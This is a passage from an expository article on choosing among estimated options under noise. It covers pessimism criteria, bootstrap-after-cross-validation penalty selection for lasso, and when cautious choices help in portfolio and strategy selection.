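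Xiao and colleagues turn this into a criterion by dividing the regret in each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value, even knowing which option is best. Pessimism is optimal by this criterion up to a logarithmic factor, while the regret of plain optimisation and of optimism can be larger by any multiple. The criterion favours pessimism partly by construction. Pessimism fails when the best option has hardly any data, but that option's value is then hard to estimate, so the criterion gives little weight to a large regret. The criterion suits a decision maker who mainly wants to avoid missing a good option that the data clearly support.

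### A quantile with a proven role

*Selecting Penalty Parameters of High-Dimensional M-Estimators Using Bootstrapping after Cross Validation* (Chetverikov and Sørensen, 2025) uses a bootstrap quantile for a different purpose, to choose the penalty for lasso-type methods. These methods minimise a loss plus a penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so the methods can handle more inputs than observations.

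The penalty has to be large enough to keep the fit from following noise. At the true coefficients, the loss on unlimited data is flat in every direction, but on a sample, noise alone gives it a small slope along each coefficient. If the penalty exceeds the steepest of these slopes, following noise far from the true coefficients can't improve the penalised fit, and standard results then limit the estimation error. A much larger penalty would also suppress real effects. The natural target is therefore a high quantile of the steepest slope, such as the 95% quantile, increased slightly for safety.

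Suppose there are 100 observations of 20 independent inputs, the inputs and the noise all have variance one, and the loss is half the average squared error. Each slope of the loss then has a standard error of 0.1, and the steepest of the 20 is below about 0.30 in 95% of samples. With 1,000 inputs, this 95% quantile rises to about 0.41. In real data the inputs are correlated and the noise is uneven, so the quantile has no simple formula and is estimated with the bootstrap.

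The slopes at the true coefficients are unknown, so the method first runs cross-validation and uses the held-out errors as estimates of the noise. It then multiplies each observation's contribution to the slopes by a random number, records the steepest slope, and repeats this many times to find the quantile. Chetverikov and Sørensen prove how fast the resulting estimates approach the truth as the data grow.

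This quantile applies to the largest of many errors, so it accounts for the search across coefficients, which bootstrap quantile selection does not do. The noise slopes also have a known centre of zero, unlike a candidate's resampled scores.

Even so, the evidence for better estimates is limited. In Chetverikov and Sørensen's simulations, neither their method nor ordinary cross-validation always estimated the coefficients better, though their method could do better for inference, such as confidence intervals and significance tests. They also applied it to Fryer's 2019 study of racial differences in police use of force and confirmed its findings.

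### Where caution should help

A cautious choice should help when some candidates' scores are noisier than others, and either the list of candidates is long or there is reason to think that good candidates tend to have less noisy scores. These conditions may hold for a manager choosing among strategies with track records of different lengths, but not for a trader choosing among lookback windows, whose Sharpe ratios are about equally noisy.

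Lam's theorem applies only when sampling errors have finite variance. Even then, extreme observations can delay the large-sample behaviour until the sample is very large. When the data have heavy tails, voting across small subsamples can work better than using a low quantile.

Caution helps more when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters. A momentum rule has one parameter per asset and thousands of days of prices, but those days provide less information about a long window than their number suggests, because so much of what they reveal overlaps. Choosing a portfolio of 21 assets requires estimating 21 average returns and 231 variances and covariances, so shrinkage or greater risk aversion has more error to correct there. The quality of the prior guess matters as much as the amount of caution, because moving a position towards zero helps only if zero is close to the right answer.

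An investor may accept a lower average return in exchange for smaller losses or less sensitivity to market changes. Lam thinks this preference belongs in the score, for instance as a penalty for variance or drawdown, and that plain optimisation of that score is then hard to beat in large samples. Such a penalty is usually clearer than a low quantile, because it states the investor's preference directly and its effect doesn't fade as the record grows. A cautious estimate is still useful to someone who needs a figure the result is unlikely to fall below, provided the estimate accounts for the search over parameters.
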